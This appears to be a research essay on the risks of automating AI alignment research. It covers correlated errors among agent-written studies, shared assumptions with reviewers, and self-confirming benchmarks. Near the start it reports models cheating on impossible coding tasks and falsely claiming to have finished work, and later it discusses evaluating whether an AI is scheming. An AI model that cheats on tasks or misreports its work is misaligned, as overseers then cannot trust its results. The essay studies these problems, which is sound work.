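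They expect errors anyway, because alignment research involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. But human judgement is systematically flawed on the hard-to-supervise ones, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about much more capable models.

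Training an agent on human ratings of its alignment research rewards work that looks right to the raters, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that raters overlook. If the raters learned the field from the alignment literature, its framings will probably look right to them, and the training would strengthen the assumptions the agent inherited from that literature.

The evidence from current systems is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both are failures of honesty, and people can catch many such errors fairly easily. Wei Dai suggested in a forum comment that an AI's innocent mistakes on hard alignment problems might be more dangerous than low effort, because people can already notice it on easy tasks.

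Nobody seems to have measured how well safety researchers catch such mistakes. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a blind test in which they review faulty AI outputs, but its author thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether to show that a whole field can share an error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through this invisible medium, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The example also gives some reason for optimism, since an experiment did expose the problem. But the evidence against the aether couldn't support relativity until someone had thought of the theory, 18 years after the experiment.

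Physicists could safely be wrong for that long, but alignment researchers may not be able to. Bowkis and colleagues claim that alignment research lacks safe feedback loops. An overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on patients shows directly what it does but may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may give misleading results. A developer training an AI to make money can start with a virtual trading account and then move to a real one, so that the risk rises gradually. There may be no such gradual steps for superintelligent AI, because the most direct test of whether it is safe is to deploy it.

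This is too broad as a claim about all alignment research. Developers can measure sycophancy in a small model or a released chatbot and correct it without a catastrophe. The claim is much stronger for failures that would appear only in a system able to do permanent harm. Researchers can better anticipate those failures if each generation of models closely resembles the last. One commenter replying to Griffin argues that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, which would make tests on one model more informative about the next. The commenter adds that people also find alignment hard without a measurable goal.

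### How much evidence a hundred studies contain

Even if every paper is sound, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from combining them. Research agents share weights, training data and training processes, so the errors in their papers may be correlated.

Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

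σ² [1 + (n − 1) r] / n

Independent studies would have an average with variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent studies:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

| Actual studies | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

A hundred studies count as about 17 independent studies if r is 0.05 and about 5 if it is 0.2. These values are illustrative, because Bowkis and colleagues don't give a measured one. As the number of studies grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.2 it stays below five however many papers the agents write.

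Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour as that of a character it learned in pretraining. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and each result is twice as likely from a safe AI as from a schemer. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

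Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would be as likely as a safe AI to produce all ten results. The results are then at least a tenth as likely from a schemer as from a safe AI, so the odds that the AI is safe can't exceed 10 to 1, however many papers the agents add. The probability of scheming is about 9%, not the 0.1% the reviewer estimated. To lower it much further, the agents would have to test the theory or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

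A reviewer who knew about the shared assumption could discount the papers and avoid false confidence. But some dependencies are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers in a group can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, which a single value of r can't represent. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new AI learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail together. Having an agent select a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but reviewers would then have to trust the agent's choice.

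### Human researchers share their reading too

Human alignment researchers also read the same literature and learn from one another, and Bowkis and colleagues count the shared biases of human reviewers as a source of correlation. The argument counts against AARs in particular only if r is higher among AI systems than among people. Bowkis and colleagues say in their abstract that shared weights, data and training "may" make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. They state without hedging in the body of the paper that these add correlation, but they don't measure the effect.

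Even a modest difference would matter. If r were 0.1 for people and 0.2 for agents, nine studies by people would be worth five independent studies, while any number of studies by agents would be worth fewer than five.

Two people who have read the same papers still had different teachers and remember different things, but five AARs running on one model have identical weights. They differ only by chance and by what they have read since the run began. Agents trained against the same reward model also inherit its biases. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents without assigned directions concentrated on a few approaches, although their shared forum may have contributed to this.

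On the other hand, whole fields of human researchers have agreed on a mistake, as physicists did about the aether. People also have jobs and reputations to protect, which gives them reasons to conform that an AAR may not have. A laboratory can make its agents more varied by assigning them different directions or using models from several developers. Suppose four developers' models each produce 25 studies, with r at 0.2 between studies from the same model and 0.05 between studies from different models. The hundred studies then count as 10.5 independent studies, instead of the 4.8 they would count as if one model had produced them all.

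How much a laboratory would gain is uncertain, because developers train their models on similar web text. GPT-5.6 Sol did keep trying different hypotheses for longer than Claude Opus 4.8 on one unpublished research question, but that was a single rerun.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes" that don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Human reviewers may miss such mistakes because they wouldn't make them themselves. But if AI and human errors differ, a human study and an AI study of the same question are less likely to both be wrong.

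If the correlation r is 0.1 among people, 0.2 among agents and zero between the two groups, ten studies from each would count as 8.5 independent ones, compared with 6.9 for twenty human studies and 4.2 for twenty AI studies. People have to keep doing their own studies to get the benefit of mixing, since someone who only approves an agent's paper adds much less independent evidence.

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) and its reviewers probably share some mistaken assumptions about what to study, because the AAR learned its assumptions from papers that the reviewers read or wrote. The AAR can make technical errors unlike those people make, but this difference doesn't protect against assumptions it shares with its reviewers.

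Researchers could measure r on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results fall outside a model's training data. Experimenters could ask many agents and many people to predict those results, then count how often two of them make the same error. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time and a pair is wrong together 8% of the time, then

r = (0.08 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25

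Independent agents would be wrong together 4% of the time. Hard questions also cause shared errors among people, so the right comparison is how often people are wrong together on the same questions. The experimenters would also need to ask which explanation is correct, since agents could differ widely in their technical predictions and still favour the same explanation.

### Benchmarks that confirm their own assumptions

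An AAR can run hundreds of experiments without testing its framing if every result is a score on a benchmark built on that framing.

Suppose a benchmark uses only questions that a model first answers correctly. A simulated user then objects, and the benchmark counts any change of answer as sycophancy. Here are two models, with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a correct answer when a user objects | 95% | 80% |
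| Corrects a wrong answer when a user points out the error | 10% | 70% |
| Benchmark score | 95% | 80% |
| Correct at the end of a real dispute | 69.5% | 77% |

If the model's first answer is right in 70% of real disputes, as in the last row, Model B ends up right more often than Model A, but an AAR working from the benchmark would still keep A. It would then look for ways to make A even less likely to change its answers. Because the AAR never tests whether a higher score means a better model, it would take each gain as further evidence that sycophancy is a habit to train away.

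A second benchmark doesn't help if it uses the same definition, and Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks tested the same mechanisms as the visible ones. The Petri audits were a more independent check, and their sycophancy results differed from the benchmarks' on whether the novelty filter had helped. But the model that judges an audit also needs a definition of sycophancy, and it may have learned the usual one.

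The score in the weak-to-strong experiment also relied on an assumption, because the experiment used a weak model's labels in place of human supervision. Wen and colleagues' agents raised the score without testing whether a weak model's mistakes resemble a person's. If human mistakes are more systematic, a method that works by filtering out scattered labelling errors could fail with human supervisors.

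One of Carlsmith's proposed experiments would test this more directly. Developers would leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialties, who can't judge such work well, would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. The supervisors would be real people working beyond their expertise, and string theorists would already know the answers.

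The choice of problems can also keep an assumption from being tested. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI, so they studied failures that public benchmarks already measure. That is a sensible start, but if AARs only ever worked on such failures, they would depend on the benchmark makers' definitions.

Letting agents design the benchmarks wouldn't necessarily solve this. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce metrics with flaws that people find hard to spot, which would affect all later research that optimises those metrics. An AAR that sees sycophancy as a habit could build a benchmark that counts how often a model reverses its answers. The next AAR would find that training away the habit raises the score, and a third might read both papers as independent support for the same diagnosis.

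Someone has to test the benchmark itself, for example by adding disputes in which the user is right, or by checking whether models with higher scores reach more correct answers in real conversations. An AAR could run either test, but neither would improve its leaderboard position.
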